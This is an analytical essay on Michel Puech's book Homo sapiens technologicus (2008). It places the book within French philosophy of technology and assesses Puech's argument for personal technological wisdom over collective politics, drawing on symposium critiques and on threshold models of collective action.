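# Michel Puech's "Homo sapiens technologicus" (2008): technology, wisdom and the dispute over politics

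## The book and the French debate about technology

*Homo sapiens technologicus* is a book by the French philosopher Michel Puech, published by Le Pommier in 2008. The title is Puech's name for the book's subject, the present-day human being, whose life takes shape together with technology and who, in his view, still has to learn to live wisely with it. The subtitle is *Philosophie de la technologie contemporaine, philosophie de la sagesse contemporaine* ("Philosophy of contemporary technology, philosophy of contemporary wisdom"). By wisdom Puech means a practical ability to live well, exercised in daily conduct, rather than theoretical knowledge or a code of rules.

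The book has well over four hundred pages and at least 350 notes, and politics comes late in it. Section 3.2 is titled "Désuétude de la politique" (the obsolescence of politics). Between pages 304 and 367, Puech discusses civil disobedience, the withdrawal of consent, and the exercises people in antiquity used to work on their own character.

Puech was a *maître de conférences*, roughly an associate professor, at the University of Paris IV, the Sorbonne. Nonfiction's *Michel Puech*, an author profile on a French review site, describes a classically trained philosopher who gradually moved into the critical analysis of modernity, above all of technology, and then into the ethics of sustainability. His article titles fit that description. The bibliography in sdvig press' *Michel Puech* lists work on the notion of law in the theory of knowledge in 2005 and on "slow catastrophes" in 2009. In a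 later biographical note, Puech says his subject is modern wisdom, which he approaches through philosophy of technology, applied ethics and Asian schools of thought. According to his profile at The Conversation, he also teaches in engineering and business schools and advises firms. This work probably gives him more contact with engineers and managers than most philosophical critics of technology have had.

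Puech was not well known in the field when the book appeared. In *Experimentation in Technological Wisdom*, Goeminne (2013) recalls meeting him at a workshop at Roskilde University in 2008. Goeminne had by then read Bruno Latour, Gilbert Simondon and Bernard Stiegler, the French authors a newcomer would look up, but had never heard of Puech. In 2009 the philosopher Daniel Parrochia published a survey of French-language philosophy of technology from Descartes onward that did not include Puech.

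### "Technique" and "technologie"

French has two words where English mostly uses one. "Technique" covers tools and skills of any age, while "technologie" can name the modern systems and devices that Puech writes about. That use of "technologie" is fairly recent, and its older use helps to explain why there was so little philosophy of technology in France. Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude-Vincent (2018) recount this history in *Is There a French Philosophy of Technology?*, which opens a collection that includes a chapter by Puech.

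In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, *la technologie* meant the study of the useful arts, such as crafts and manufactures, in the spirit of Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie*. The present English sense of "technology" comes from the German *die Technik*, which meant the industrial arts and their material means of production. French had no equivalent for a long time. People spoke of the technique of painting or masonry, but hardly ever of *la technique* by itself. Alfred Espinas complained of this gap in 1897. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), Henri Bergson wrote extensively about tools, machines and fabrication but never used the noun *la technique*.

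André Lalande's *Vocabulaire technique et critique de la philosophie*, the dictionary that French philosophy students relied on throughout the twentieth century, defines "technologie" as the theory or philosophy of techniques. Loeve and colleagues point out that this definition makes the phrase "philosophy of technology" redundant.

Puech's subtitle includes the phrase "philosophy of contemporary technology". Lalande's dictionary defines "technologie" as the philosophy of techniques, which would make the phrase redundant. It makes sense only if "technologie" has its newer, international meaning, so the choice of word suggests a book concerned with the devices and systems of its own time more than with the older question of what *la technique* has been since the first tool. This is weak evidence, because French usage is inconsistent. Jacques Ellul, for example, used *la technique* for something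 so systematic that translators often render it as "technology".

### Hostility, enthusiasm and indifference

Philosophers were hopeful about technology before they were suspicious of it. Francis Bacon and Descartes expected applied science to make people masters of nature and improve their lives, and this confidence lasted well into the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* puts the turning point at Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that bans machines for fear that they will develop into a race and replace humankind. After two world wars, Auschwitz and Hiroshima, the critical attitude prevailed among philosophers.

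Scholars usually credit the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019) with popularising the word "technoscience", as Simons (2025) explains in *What Will Happen to Humanity in a Million Years?*. Hottois wanted a term for science as an activity that not only describes the world but also intervenes in it with machines. He gave a lecture on the two opposing attitudes in the debate about technology, technophobia and technophilia. Technophobes see technology itself as a threat to human life, while technophiles expect it to solve human problems. In *La technoscience*, Hottois begins from three typical attitudes that Pierre Ducassé, a philosopher and historian of techniques, described in the 1950s and considered inadequate.

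Ducassé placed hostility to technology in a very old tradition of distrusting artifice and trusting the natural order, one that many thinkers, past and present, have shared. He placed enthusiasm outside philosophy by definition, because anyone who assumes that every problem has a technical solution leaves philosophy nothing to do. Indifference rests on the belief that techniques are neutral means, which philosophers may ignore because their business is with ends. Ducassé thought this neutrality was an illusion and objected that the indifferent close the debate before it has begun.

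Two works published in 1954 did most to shape the hostile side of the debate. In one of them, *La technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, Ellul, a jurist by training, argued that technique has become autonomous. It drives economic, political and social change, moral judgment does not constrain it, and whatever is technically possible will sooner or later be done. On this view, people do what technique requires rather than using it as a means, and the only way out is to return to a culture of symbol and word, which for Ellul meant Christian culture.

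In "The Question Concerning Technology", Martin Heidegger argued that modern technology is the last stage of a 2,500-year history in which the West forgot the question of what it is to be. He thought that Greek *technè* had helped nature to unfold, while modern technology treats nature, including human beings, as a stock of material and energy to be exploited without limit. He called this all-embracing arrangement *Gestell*, and held that people cannot end it by their own efforts and can at most prepare for a change by thinking and speaking differently.

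The obvious weak point in Ellul's thesis is the claim that technology is autonomous. Thinkers in the tradition of the Frankfurt School, which developed critical social theory in Germany, reply that somebody always wants, plans and pays for technical development. They argue that calling the process unstoppable serves the few who profit from it by excusing them in the eyes of everyone else. Michel Henry, a French phenomenologist, was as gloomy as Ellul about modern technical civilisation, but he thought its independence was an illusion, since all science and technology springs from living subjects who have tried to forget themselves. Ellul regarded the social and political critics as only subtler examples of technical rationality. That answer protects his thesis but is a weak defence, because it is hard to think of an objection it could not dismiss in the same way. Hottois thinks Ellul exaggerated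 autonomy to the point of caricature.

In *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques*, a thesis of 1958, Simondon blamed culture rather than technology, because culture misunderstands technical objects. He argued that elites with a literary education still pictured technique as a giant toolbox, long after it had become a network that surrounds everyone. In his view, a culture that cannot absorb the technique around it produces anxiety and alienation, which are sometimes expressed as technophobia. He proposed education on the scale of the *Encyclopédie*, so that culture could absorb knowledge of how machines work and regulate life accordingly.

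Hottois calls this position technophile and humanist, which shows how loosely the word "technophile" is used. Simondon did not believe that every problem has a technical solution. He wanted culture to stay above technique, and he expected human beings to improve by cultural means while machines transformed only their surroundings. By Ducassé's definition he was not a technophile. Hottois has a better example in the American physician and bioethicist H. T. Engelhardt, who holds that free persons may remodel their own bodies and that several species may in the long run descend from ours. Hottois also takes a position of his own in the lecture. He faults Simondon for not extending technical transformation to the human body, and he closes in sympathy with a future of many techniques and many humanities, provided that it preserves diversity and reduces suffering. "Technophilia" can therefore mean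 faith in technical solutions or little more than a refusal to be afraid of technology. Puech rejects technophilia in the first, stronger sense, but he could easily pass for a technophile in the second.

The larger camp in the French debate was hostile to technology. Hottois quotes Jean-Yves Goffi, who wrote in 1988 that the list of contemporary technophobic authors is practically endless, and adds that this is especially true of French philosophers and intellectuals. In 2023, the introduction to the French collection *Les philosophies des techniques* still disclaimed any "facile" technophobia that preaches a return to a nature free of technique, and called such a return illusory.

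The indifference Ducassé described is harder to judge. Until recently France had no university chair in philosophy of technology and no journal for it, and a learned society that Hottois and Daniel Cérézuelle founded in the early 1990s went largely dormant. Ellul had more readers in the United States than in France. For decades Simondon's work was known mostly to architects, designers and ergonomics engineers. This suggests indifference, but Loeve and colleagues argue that French philosophers never made technology a separate speciality because they met it everywhere, in biology, politics and the theory of knowledge. The work of Bergson and Georges Canguilhem supports their argument. But as editors of a volume meant to make a French community visible, they had a reason to prefer the kinder explanation, and it does not easily explain why philosophers neglected Simondon.

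### The empirical turn

While French authors worked in isolation, the field was changing elsewhere. From the 1980s to the 2000s, in what is usually called the "empirical turn", philosophers stopped asking about technology in general and began to study particular devices, how engineers make them and how people use them. Alessio Gerola locates this movement chiefly in Northern Europe and the English-speaking world.

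Brey (2010), in *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn*, describes the objections that supporters of the empirical turn had to the "classical" philosophy of Heidegger, Ellul and their contemporaries. They found it one-sidedly pessimistic. They also found it determinist, because it presented technology as a force with its own logic and fixed consequences, whereas sociologists were showing case by case that devices could have turned out differently and had different effects in different settings. Finally, they found it too abstract, a theory of "Technology-with-a-capital-T" that had little to offer on any actual machine. These faults are connected, because someone who thinks that technology is one thing and that nobody steers it has no basis for proposing a better design or a better use.

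This dissatisfaction led to two different programmes. Some philosophers kept the old question of what technology does to human life and society, but asked it about concrete cases. The American Don Ihde described how instruments and devices mediate between people and their surroundings, and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek later extended this approach, called postphenomenology, to moral questions. Others, among them Joseph Pitt, Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, thought the old question had distracted philosophers from technology itself, and set out to describe the practice and products of engineering first.

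Hottois also influenced the empirical turn. Simons shows that Verbeek and Hans Achterhuis, both Dutch philosophers of the turn, took from him the idea that ethics should "guide" technical development rather than shut it out or let it run unchecked. They did not adopt his method, which relied far more on science fiction and speculative scenarios than on case studies.

France had its own movement toward things, which Loeve and colleagues trace to Simondon and to François Dagognet, who urged philosophers to study the most ordinary objects of daily life. In their view, the Dutch and American work treats a device mainly as something that stands between a person and the world, while the French authors they discuss also ask what happens to an object apart from its users. Plastics, for instance, last long after they stop being commodities.

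The turn has had its own critics. *Vertical Technologies and Relational Values* largely accepts a recent complaint that philosophers who focus on finished artifacts have neglected the materials in them and the mining and politics behind those materials.

Most of the evidence on where Puech stands in this debate dates from after 2008, but it places him with the newer philosophers of technology. Goeminne met him at a workshop in Roskilde that Verbeek also attended, so Puech knew people in this group. Tsjalling Swierstra, a philosopher at Maastricht, later placed him squarely on the newer side. Swierstra's *Does an Old Art Suffice for New Problems?* (2015), a reply to Puech's *A Non-confrontational Art of Living in the Technosphere and Infosphere* (2015), describes classical philosophy of technology as "deeply technophobic" and governed by one worry, that objects might end up ruling over subjects.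 Modern philosophers of technology start instead from practical dealings in which people and their tools shape each other, and Swierstra finds the same starting point in Puech. His picture of the classical period is too sweeping, since Simondon wrote in the middle of it and fits no part of the description, but his placing of Puech seems right. Puech himself has contrasted Heidegger's "gloomy destiny tales" with the work of the postphenomenologists, who applied the same philosophical tools to daily life.

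Puech has also wanted philosophers to do more than describe technology. In *Wisdom in the technosphere*, his chapter in the 2018 collection, he calls for a "pragmatic and pluralistic turn" that draws on ancient and non-Western ideas of wisdom. In his 2016 book in English, he writes instead of an "ethical turn". His examples there are a smartphone interface, a Dyson vacuum cleaner and the familiar noise of an antique one. He thinks experiences of such things can have moral significance and may even help a person to build a self.

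## Humans as technological beings, and the case against fear and worship of technology

The idea that a vacuum cleaner might help a person to build a self depends on a view of what human beings are. In *Homo sapiens technologicus*, Puech argues from that view to the need for wisdom. His argument has four steps:

1. Humans and artefacts form each other. People make things, and living with those things changes what people do, notice and expect. One contributor to a symposium on the book writes that Puech works with an ontology, a basic picture of what there is, that our coexistence with artefacts constitutes.
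2. Technology is therefore a form of life and not a set of neutral tools. A neutral tool would serve its user's purposes and leave them as they were. Goeminne draws on the notion of "forms of life" in his contribution to the symposium. In his 2016 book, Puech calls technology "even more than our world, our form of life, our civilization", since it also changes the world.
3. It makes no sense, then, to reject technology wholesale or to trust it wholesale. Swierstra sums up Puech's position as neither fighting technology nor succumbing to it. People should select artefacts, adapt to them and put them to uses of their own.
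4. What people lack is wisdom in living with technology. In his 2018 chapter, Puech describes the technosphere, the whole of the technical objects and systems among which people live, as morally disruptive. He treats this as a "sapiential challenge", meaning a challenge to become wise.

The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published the symposium online in 2013 and in its fourth issue of 2014, on pages 581 to 608. The contributors included Goeminne, Tamar Sharon and Yoni Van Den Eede, and Puech replied to them. They made their own translations of the French passages they quoted, in consultation with him. The title of Sharon's (2013) contribution, *A return to wisdom via our technological relation to the world*, expresses the last step of the argument, that people reach wisdom through technology rather than by avoiding it. The word "return" also fits Puech's habit of drawing on ancient schools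 of philosophy.

### How artefacts form people

Puech shares his starting point with many French authors. Loeve and colleagues count an anthropological approach among the main features of French philosophy of technology. They note that its ethics, unlike most applied ethics, is usually based on a view of the human being.

The premise can be a claim about how the species evolved or about how the world appears to people alive now. Dubois (2020) makes the evolutionary claim, reversing Benjamin Franklin's phrase "tool-making animal" to call *Homo sapiens* a "tool-made animal". He argues that continuous use of techniques over a very long time favoured neoteny, the persistence of juvenile traits in adults, so that human biology and human techniques evolved together. Vial (2012) makes the second claim in *La structure de la révolution numérique*, which holds that technique has always conditioned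 our whole relation to the world. On this view, computers renewed a process that was already under way.

Puech mainly needs the second meaning, because nobody can practise wisdom about the evolution of the species. The first meaning is of more limited use to him. If Dubois is right, humans have never existed without technique, so nobody can appeal to a human without technique as a standard.

One critic in the symposium complains that Puech overuses chiasmus, the repetition of a phrase with its parts reversed, and that it sometimes seems to replace argument. "Humans make tools and tools make humans" is a chiasmus, and it does not explain how a tool changes anyone. Dubois offers a mechanism for the species, but an explanation of how tools change a single life has to come from particular devices.

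Puech's 2016 book discusses two vacuum cleaners, a Dyson and an antique. If they were neutral tools, the only question would be which one removes more dust. But an owner who can clean a room in five minutes with the Dyson may start cleaning it every day, and may come to see dirt on a floor that would once have passed as clean. The machine has then changed its owner's standard of cleanliness, and so the purpose it was bought to serve. The owner of the antique may keep it because its sound recalls a childhood home, and may learn to repair it.

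Puech recommends noticing what a machine does to the household, then deciding how clean the floor needs to be and which machine deserves a place in the home. A determined opponent of technology would do without either machine, while a determined enthusiast would replace each one as soon as a better model appeared. It is hard to accept that the noise alone has moral significance, since liking an old sound looks like a matter of taste. The claim is easier to accept for repair, which takes patience and care for an object.

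### The case for fear

The better technophobes accept that people have always used tools, so the account of co-formation is not enough to refute them. They object to the system those tools now form. In *La technique et le façonnement du monde*, Vincent (2007) asked whether techniques that join into a system produce an exponential growth of power that enslaves individuals, groups and societies. In his account, these techniques impose interdependent norms that nobody can resist, and these norms discipline bodies and minds in a process that is becoming totalitarian. Vincent is less fatalistic than Ellul because he thinks ethical and political criticism can still contain the process.

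Daniel Cérézuelle, who co-founded the French learned society with Hottois, argues in *La technique et la chair* (2011) that we should slow technical change because human beings are creatures of flesh. Ivanov (2012) comments on the book at length in *Trends in Philosophy of Technology*.

Puech answers that people cannot treat technology as an enemy, because it has helped make them who they are. Swierstra reads him as saying that people and technology are not in conflict. Puech also seems to think that critical rejection of technology disrupts the self just as uncritical acceptance does, so opposing it brings no peace.

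This argument answers those who imagine a human nature untouched by technique, but not Vincent. We have no reason to think well of something just because it formed us, since oppressive families and unjust states also form the people who grow up in them. If artefacts shape us as deeply as Puech believes, the discipline that Vincent fears must also shape us more deeply. Telling people to choose their devices does not help much either, because the norms Vincent describes depend on one another. An employee who decides against a smartphone may find that the employer, the bank and the children's school all assume one. To answer Vincent, Puech would have to show that personal choices can weaken such a system, which is a claim about collective life.

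Cérézuelle's argument also holds, at least in part. Bodies and techniques may have evolved together, as Dubois says, but they did so over a very long time. Vial reports that the share of European households with an internet connection rose from 49 per cent in 2006 to 73 per cent in 2011. Slow co-evolution does not show that people can adjust comfortably to such rapid change. Puech can reply that people learn much faster than they evolve, which is true, and that wisdom is a kind of learning. But he then needs to give some reason to think that people can learn it quickly enough.

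### The case for worship

Few philosophers defend technophilia under that name, but most people may live by something close to it. According to the review essay *À quoi bon contester les nouvelles technologies*, a large majority regards new technologies, innovation and economic growth as the only realistic way forward. Intellectuals, meanwhile, have produced many alarmed books, articles and films. Its question is what use all this protest is when it visibly fails to catch on and strikes some people as slightly elitist. Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, expressed the popular view in 1990 when he called the computer the most remarkable tool ever invented, a bicycle for the mind. Vial places these words at the front of his thesis.

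A more philosophical case starts from Puech's own premise. In *Homo Technologicus Comes of Age*, Longo argues that instruments turn the people who make them into *Homo technologicus*, a "symbiont" of biology and technology that never stops changing. Longo adds that this change has lately become deliberate, and now aims at therapy, which repairs natural abilities, and enhancement, which improves them or creates new ones. A technophile can go further than Longo's description requires and argue that if tools have always made human beings, there is no natural point at which this should stop, and it would be better to do deliberately and well what our ancestors did by accident.

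Puech's name for the human being differs from Longo's by one word, *sapiens*, and his answer to the technophile depends on it. People can have the power to change themselves without knowing what to become. Technology can give them more options and make each one easier to take up, but somebody still has to choose. More options and more ease would not help the modern self, which Puech, in Swierstra's summary, finds disrupted and indecisive, lost among the abundance and ease that technology has created.

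This answer is better than the one to the technophobe. It refutes the belief that technology as such will solve human problems, because some of those problems are about what to want. It doesn't refute the more modest view that vaccines, washing machines and search engines have done far more good than harm and that the next inventions probably will too, but Puech has no need to deny this. His answer also allows for enhancement, provided that people undertake it wisely.

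Swierstra does not see why disruption should count as a problem, since people also learn and grow through it and need to avoid it only if equanimity is the goal of life. He also finds that Puech's remedy does not fit his diagnosis. Puech describes consumers who embrace technology and lose their way, but the non-confrontation he prescribes seems meant for critics who oppose it.

The four steps allow a partial reply to this second doubt. The consumer and the critic make a similar mistake, because each has settled on an attitude to technology in general and so sees no reason to look closely at any one device. Both could benefit from the habit of selecting. But Puech calls the remedy "non-confrontation", which fits only the critic. His distinction between negative and positive motives is also weak. He thinks opposition has negative motives, such as avoiding harm, while the art of living has positive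 ones, such as sustainability or ease of use. Swierstra doubts that people can separate these so sharply. Somebody who repairs an old vacuum cleaner to be sustainable is also trying to avoid waste.

### Wisdom and the authentic self

In his 2015 article, Puech calls the art of living in the technosphere an "existential virtuosity" and treats it as part of practical wisdom. A virtuoso has practised until the right movement comes easily, so the term suits devices that people use many times a day without deliberating. Puech's 2018 chapter takes methods from virtue ethics, which asks what character a good person has, and from care ethics, which begins with attention to particular others and their needs. His 2016 book also connects wisdom with power over oneself. Simondon had called for a culture that understands how machines work, whereas Puech asks how to live with them. Understanding a telephone's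 circuits does not ensure that a person can put it down.

Part of this wisdom comes from Buddhism, which worries Swierstra. He admits that he is no expert, but he suspects that Buddhism is too adaptive, an art of living for a world that people mostly could not control and were therefore not responsible for. Technology has opened the world to human intervention, even though technology itself has come to look inevitable. An attitude suited to something people cannot control, such as a monsoon, may not suit a machine that they designed and could redesign. The charge of passivity is too strong, because Puech tells people to select and reappropriate technologies as well as adapt to them. However, choosing among existing technologies gives people less power than deciding which ones become available.

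The self that exercises this wisdom should be authentic. A contributor to the symposium compares Puech with Charles Taylor, the Canadian philosopher who defended an ethics of authenticity. For Taylor, authentic individuals work out their own identities in relation to the moral ontology of a community, its shared sense of what is real and what matters, rather than following whatever they happen to prefer. Such an identity has value because it is personal and also relates to something beyond the person. The contributor finds the same structure in Puech, except that the background is coexistence with artefacts.

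The substitution makes Puech's view more concrete than Taylor's, since a telephone, a car and a kitchen do partly shape a modern person's identity. But it also removes the shared standards by which members of a community can criticise one another. Artefacts give people habits and opportunities, but no standard for telling good habits from bad ones. Puech therefore has to find his standards elsewhere, in the humanist, pragmatist and Asian traditions he combines in the 2016 book. He has to argue separately for the philosophy of wisdom in his subtitle, because it does not follow from the philosophy of technology.

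### Whom the figure describes

One critic in the symposium thinks that *Homo sapiens technologicus*, which sounds like a name for everybody, describes a particular sort of person. The critic deliberately calls the figure "he" because the book never mentions gender, and takes this silence as a sign that both the liberal autonomous subject and philosophy of technology are masculine. One example is Puech's discussion of "le grand homme" (the great man) on page 332. The critic also cites the philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, for whom "man" forms an identity in a monologue that opposes and absorbs whatever differs from it. Feminist and postcolonial writers object that this harms others, and some also question whether people are as transparent to themselves and as constantly rational as such an identity presumes.

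Puech replied that he used masculine pronouns because feminine ones would have looked strongly ideological to French readers in 2008 and been counterproductive. This is a fair explanation of the pronouns, but it doesn't explain why a long book about daily life with technology leaves gender out. Gender matters even in the example of the vacuum cleaner, because in many homes the person who enjoys the clean floor is not the one who cleans it, and the two may disagree about which machine is a wise choice.

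The charge that Puech assumes an autonomous subject is harder to settle. He holds that artefacts help to form the self, which conflicts with the liberal picture of a self-sufficient individual. But his remedy is demanding, since individuals must observe, select and reappropriate mostly alone. The same critic remarks that Puech analyses his own subjective world painstakingly and then often restates the results as if they were objective. Puech can come across as a detached spectator of people who are immersed in their devices and find reflection and ethical action a heavy burden.

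Money is a further difficulty. The critic alludes ironically to the British Conservative politician Keith Joseph, who argued that poverty is not unfreedom, since someone who cannot afford dinner at the Peninsula Hotel is still free to dine there. A freedom that one cannot afford to use is merely formal, and for many people the freedom to compose a wise life out of well-chosen devices may be of this kind. Swierstra suspects that the self who suffers from too much abundance and ease is mostly middle or upper class. If so, the poor may not have the problem that Puech wants to solve.

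Puech answered the point about access with figures on ownership of computers and other connected devices worldwide. He conceded that Africa lagged behind, but thought that mobile and shared access to the web was growing rapidly. He also cited work on what users do with technology once they have it, including Jonathan Zittrain's notion of "generativity", a system's capacity to let users produce things its makers did not foresee.

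The spread of devices weakens both the objection and Swierstra's suspicion, since distraction and excess reach people along with the telephone. But Puech's book appeared in the middle of the period that Vial's figures cover, and even at the end of that period about a quarter of European households had no internet connection at home. Puech's remedy also requires more than ownership. Someone who can afford only one cheap telephone, and needs it to find work, has little choice about which one to buy or when to switch it off.

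## Personal wisdom or collective politics

In section 3.2 of *Homo sapiens technologicus*, "Désuétude de la politique", Puech treats politics as obsolescent and looks to personal conduct for much of what people usually ask of governments. Someone who needs a cheap telephone to find work, for instance, could ask for a law that limits what employers may expect of applicants. The French word *désuétude* can also describe a law that stays on the books after people have stopped applying it. That sense suits Puech, who wants people to stop waiting for political institutions but does not want them overthrown.

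### Power and consent

Puech points out on page 327 that power works from the bottom up as well as from the top down, because individuals can withdraw their consent. People usually picture the top-down kind, which rulers exercise through prohibitions and punishments. But a government also depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company depends on customers. If enough of them stop cooperating, the government or company weakens without anyone having to defeat it.

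Puech aligns himself with the American tradition of civil disobedience, which began with Henry David Thoreau. In 1846 Thoreau spent a night in jail for refusing to pay a tax to a state that tolerated slavery and the war against Mexico. He thought citizens who vote against an injustice but keep paying for it still support it.

This shows that rulers need consent, but not that politics is obsolete, since refusing a tax is a political act. Puech gives a fuller argument in *Le développement durable* (2010), which is about sustainability. He observes that public authorities are extraordinarily good at commissioning competent studies, but then carry out a symbolic 1 per cent of the advice. Drivers, meanwhile, can use less petrol today without waiting for a government to tax it up to its ecological price. He concludes that real politics now happens in microactions, small personal choices that people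 make knowing that many others may be choosing the same.

Puech considers three kinds of change that might make a society sustainable. An economic change would adapt the present economy, partly by counting ecological damage as a cost. A cultural revolution would change how people live, produce and consume. An institutional revolution would alter the market economy and the democratic system tied to it. Puech wants the cultural revolution and thinks the other two can obstruct it. He sees economic adjustment as a way to avoid deeper change, and he thinks those who seek an institutional revolution are using the wish for sustainability to serve their own political cause.

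The best argument for his choice is that personal wisdom can change what people want. Puech imagines a household with two cars that thinks it could manage with one if it made some effort. In the past, it would have made that effort to buy the second. At a red light, the cyclist now looks down on the driver of the big car. A government can tax second cars, but it can't easily stop the neighbours from admiring them. Voters who want a second car will resent the tax, which hardly matters once they stop wanting one. But laws also change what people want, which Puech's account barely allows for. Bans on smoking in offices and restaurants helped to make smoking look antisocial to people who had put up with it for years.

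Puech's argument is weakest for badly governed countries. He first blames ecological disasters "from Brazil to Bangladesh" on corrupt, powerless states and deeply unequal societies, then says that this situation depends on how individuals behave. Yet he lists violence, propaganda, neglect of education and endemic corruption among the things that stop people from building a self. People can hardly remove these by working on their own characters, and politics is supposed to provide, among other things, schools and honest officials. Puech also says it would insult these peoples to think them incapable of building democracies like those of Europe and North America, which makes democracy part of the solution.

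Puech thinks that people still need institutions. He follows the economist Amartya Sen in describing development as the expansion of people's real freedoms, and he accepts that these freedoms need institutional support. In his account, individuals and small local groups start the work, then "recruit" institutions to secure and extend it. He also cites the environmental consultants Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, who see self-reliance as a basis for refounding politics. The claim that politics should come second is much easier to defend than the claim that it is obsolete. It is also a large concession, because local groups that will eventually need institutions have to care who controls them.

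### Whether small acts add up

In *Ordinary Technoethics*, Puech's examples of microactions, from about 2012, include taking the stairs and choosing a pay-as-you-go telephone over an unlimited contract with a free new handset every year. He calls a crowded escalator beside an empty staircase a negative image of "the revolution to come". He doesn't hold individuals accountable for everything corporations do, but says individuals' microactions "supply the energy for Leviathans and Moguls". He wants "a shift from the political to the ethical", and expects it to come from users rather than from world summits or imposed restrictions. A chapter title in his later book, from 2016, mentions personal microactions.

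One person who takes the stairs instead of the lift saves almost no electricity, so Puech needs a reason to think that such acts have a collective effect. In the 2008 book he uses *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), by the American economist Thomas Schelling, to describe people who act knowing that they belong to an implicit collective. They have no organisation and may never meet. Their awareness of belonging to a collective distinguishes a microaction from a private scruple.

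Schelling's book supports Puech less than he needs. Its best-known model concerns households that would be content in a mixed neighbourhood and only want to avoid being heavily outnumbered. As they move one by one, they can produce almost complete segregation, which few of them wanted. Schelling also discusses ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, although many would have welcomed a rule requiring them. The players knew the danger and knew that their opponents were in the same position, but they still needed the rule because a player who put on a helmet alone might lose a slight advantage. Awareness of a collective is therefore not enough when acting first puts people at a disadvantage.

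In the same year, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a quantitative model of the problem, which is used here as an illustration and is not part of Puech's argument. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person will join in. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to give up their cars, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 gives up a car regardless of what the others do. The person with threshold 1 then does the same, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have given up their cars.

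Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The person with threshold 0 still acts, but nobody else will follow a single example, so the change stops at one. Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or less. If n people are acting now, F(n) will act at the next step, and the process stops when F(n) = n. In the original group F(n) = n + 1 for every n from 0 to 99, so there is always one more person ready to join. In the altered group F(1) = 1, so nobody joins the first person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but a visitor who saw both groups would probably think their values were very different.

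Some of this supports Puech. In the original group, everyone changes without a government, a party or a majority of unusually virtuous people. In the altered group, one more person willing to act without an example would bring in everyone else. His idea of an implicit collective also helps. If people assumed that at least two others were acting, without waiting to see them, three would start at once and the other 97 would follow.

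But in the model, the result may depend little on wisdom. In the altered group, 99 people are as willing as before, yet almost nothing happens. People must also be able to see or at least guess what others are doing, which is easier with cars than with thermostats. A small subsidy that lowered every threshold above zero by one would restart the change as well as a good example would, so the model gives no reason to prefer ethics to politics.

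Personal changes can also spread without being sufficient, since a hundred people can give up their cars and still have no bus. In *Le développement durable*, Puech argues that people already have the technology for a sustainable economy and mainly need to waste less. His measures include fewer cars and more compact housing, which would save on transport and heating. Individuals can sell their cars and move to smaller flats, but a public authority usually decides where the flats and bus routes go.

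### Foucault, Thoreau and struggle

Goeminne subtitled his contribution to the symposium on Puech's 2008 book "Can the Political be Kept off the Practice Ground?" He has elsewhere proposed a "politics of the imaginable" that starts from the practices people share with material things. If those practices are already political, a person cannot escape politics by practising wisdom.

One of the symposium's critics makes a related objection, that Puech misappropriates Michel Foucault's idea of techniques of the self, to which Puech refers on page 336. These techniques are exercises by which people work on their own conduct and character. In Greek and Roman antiquity, their purpose was to care for or master oneself. For Foucault, the people who do these exercises live among relations of force, combat and power, which also compel them to become selves of a certain kind. *Performing askēsis with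 technology*, a work on healthcare innovations, makes the same point about freedom, which Foucault did not conceive of as a private space that power cannot enter.

In *Ordinary Technoethics*, Puech objects to Facebook's demands on people's time, its obsession with status and its private enclosure of the digital commons. But he recommends "just don't connect, ever" rather than a crusade against it. On Foucault's view, refusing is a move in a relationship of power, and others can put those who refuse at a disadvantage. A sports club does this unintentionally when it announces its matches only on Facebook. Facebook had about a billion users in 2012 and more than three billion in 2023. Those who stayed away may have protected themselves, but they did not noticeably weaken the company.

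The charge of misappropriation is still too strong. Puech can borrow an exercise without accepting everything Foucault believed about power, and his account of consent is close to Foucault's view that the recalcitrance of the will is at the heart of every power relationship. But Puech does not explain what happens after people refuse. *A Critical Use of Foucault's Art of Living* (2017), which is not about Puech, argues that an art of existence needs a continuing critique of technologies and of the kinds of self they impose. Puech could add such a critique to his art of living, but it would bring back some of the confrontation he hopes to avoid.

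The same critic objects to Puech's use of civil disobedience. The critic argues that Americans learned self-reliance when they had few state structures to rely on, but that the same ideal now supports a neoliberal politics of radical individualism, and recalls Margaret Thatcher's denial that there is such a thing as society. A French reader who admires Thoreau from a distance may miss this. The critic cites the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu on how ideas are misunderstood when they travel between countries.

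An idea's origin does not settle what it leads to, and this idea is not only American. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that tyrants fall when their subjects stop serving them. Puech's individualism also differs from Thatcher's. He wants people to buy less, a wish a neoliberal would hardly share, and his later writings praise small communities and local networks of education and care. He also takes up the social critic Ivan Illich's idea of the "vernacular", meaning skills and goods that people manage for themselves without markets or professional experts.

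Even so, the history of civil disobedience does not support the idea that politics is obsolete. Puech notes that Gandhi owed the principles of his action to Thoreau, but Gandhi led a mass movement. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black residents stayed off the segregated buses for more than a year from December 1955. They withdrew their consent, as Puech recommends, and the bus company lost a great deal of money. They also formed an association that organised car pools, and segregation on the buses ended after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against it. The boycotters showed personal courage in walking to work, and they used that courage to win a political and legal fight.

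### Non-confrontation and technology assessment

Puech set out his idea of non-confrontation in his 2015 article on the art of living, which appeared in print in 2017. He hoped the idea would change technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's effects to inform public decisions. He described two earlier periods of assessment, first political critique and then ethical evaluation, and proposed "existential awareness" as the next approach.

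Puech's impatience with official ethics comes partly from his work as a consultant. In *Ordinary Technoethics* he describes employees who pin an ethics charter to the wall, sigh, and carry on as before. He agrees with the neuroscientist Francisco Varela that ethics is a skill that people learn through practice, much as they learn their native language. If so, a committee that derives rules from principles will miss most of it. That is a good reason to study how people use devices, but not to stop assessing them before they go on sale, when designers can still change them.

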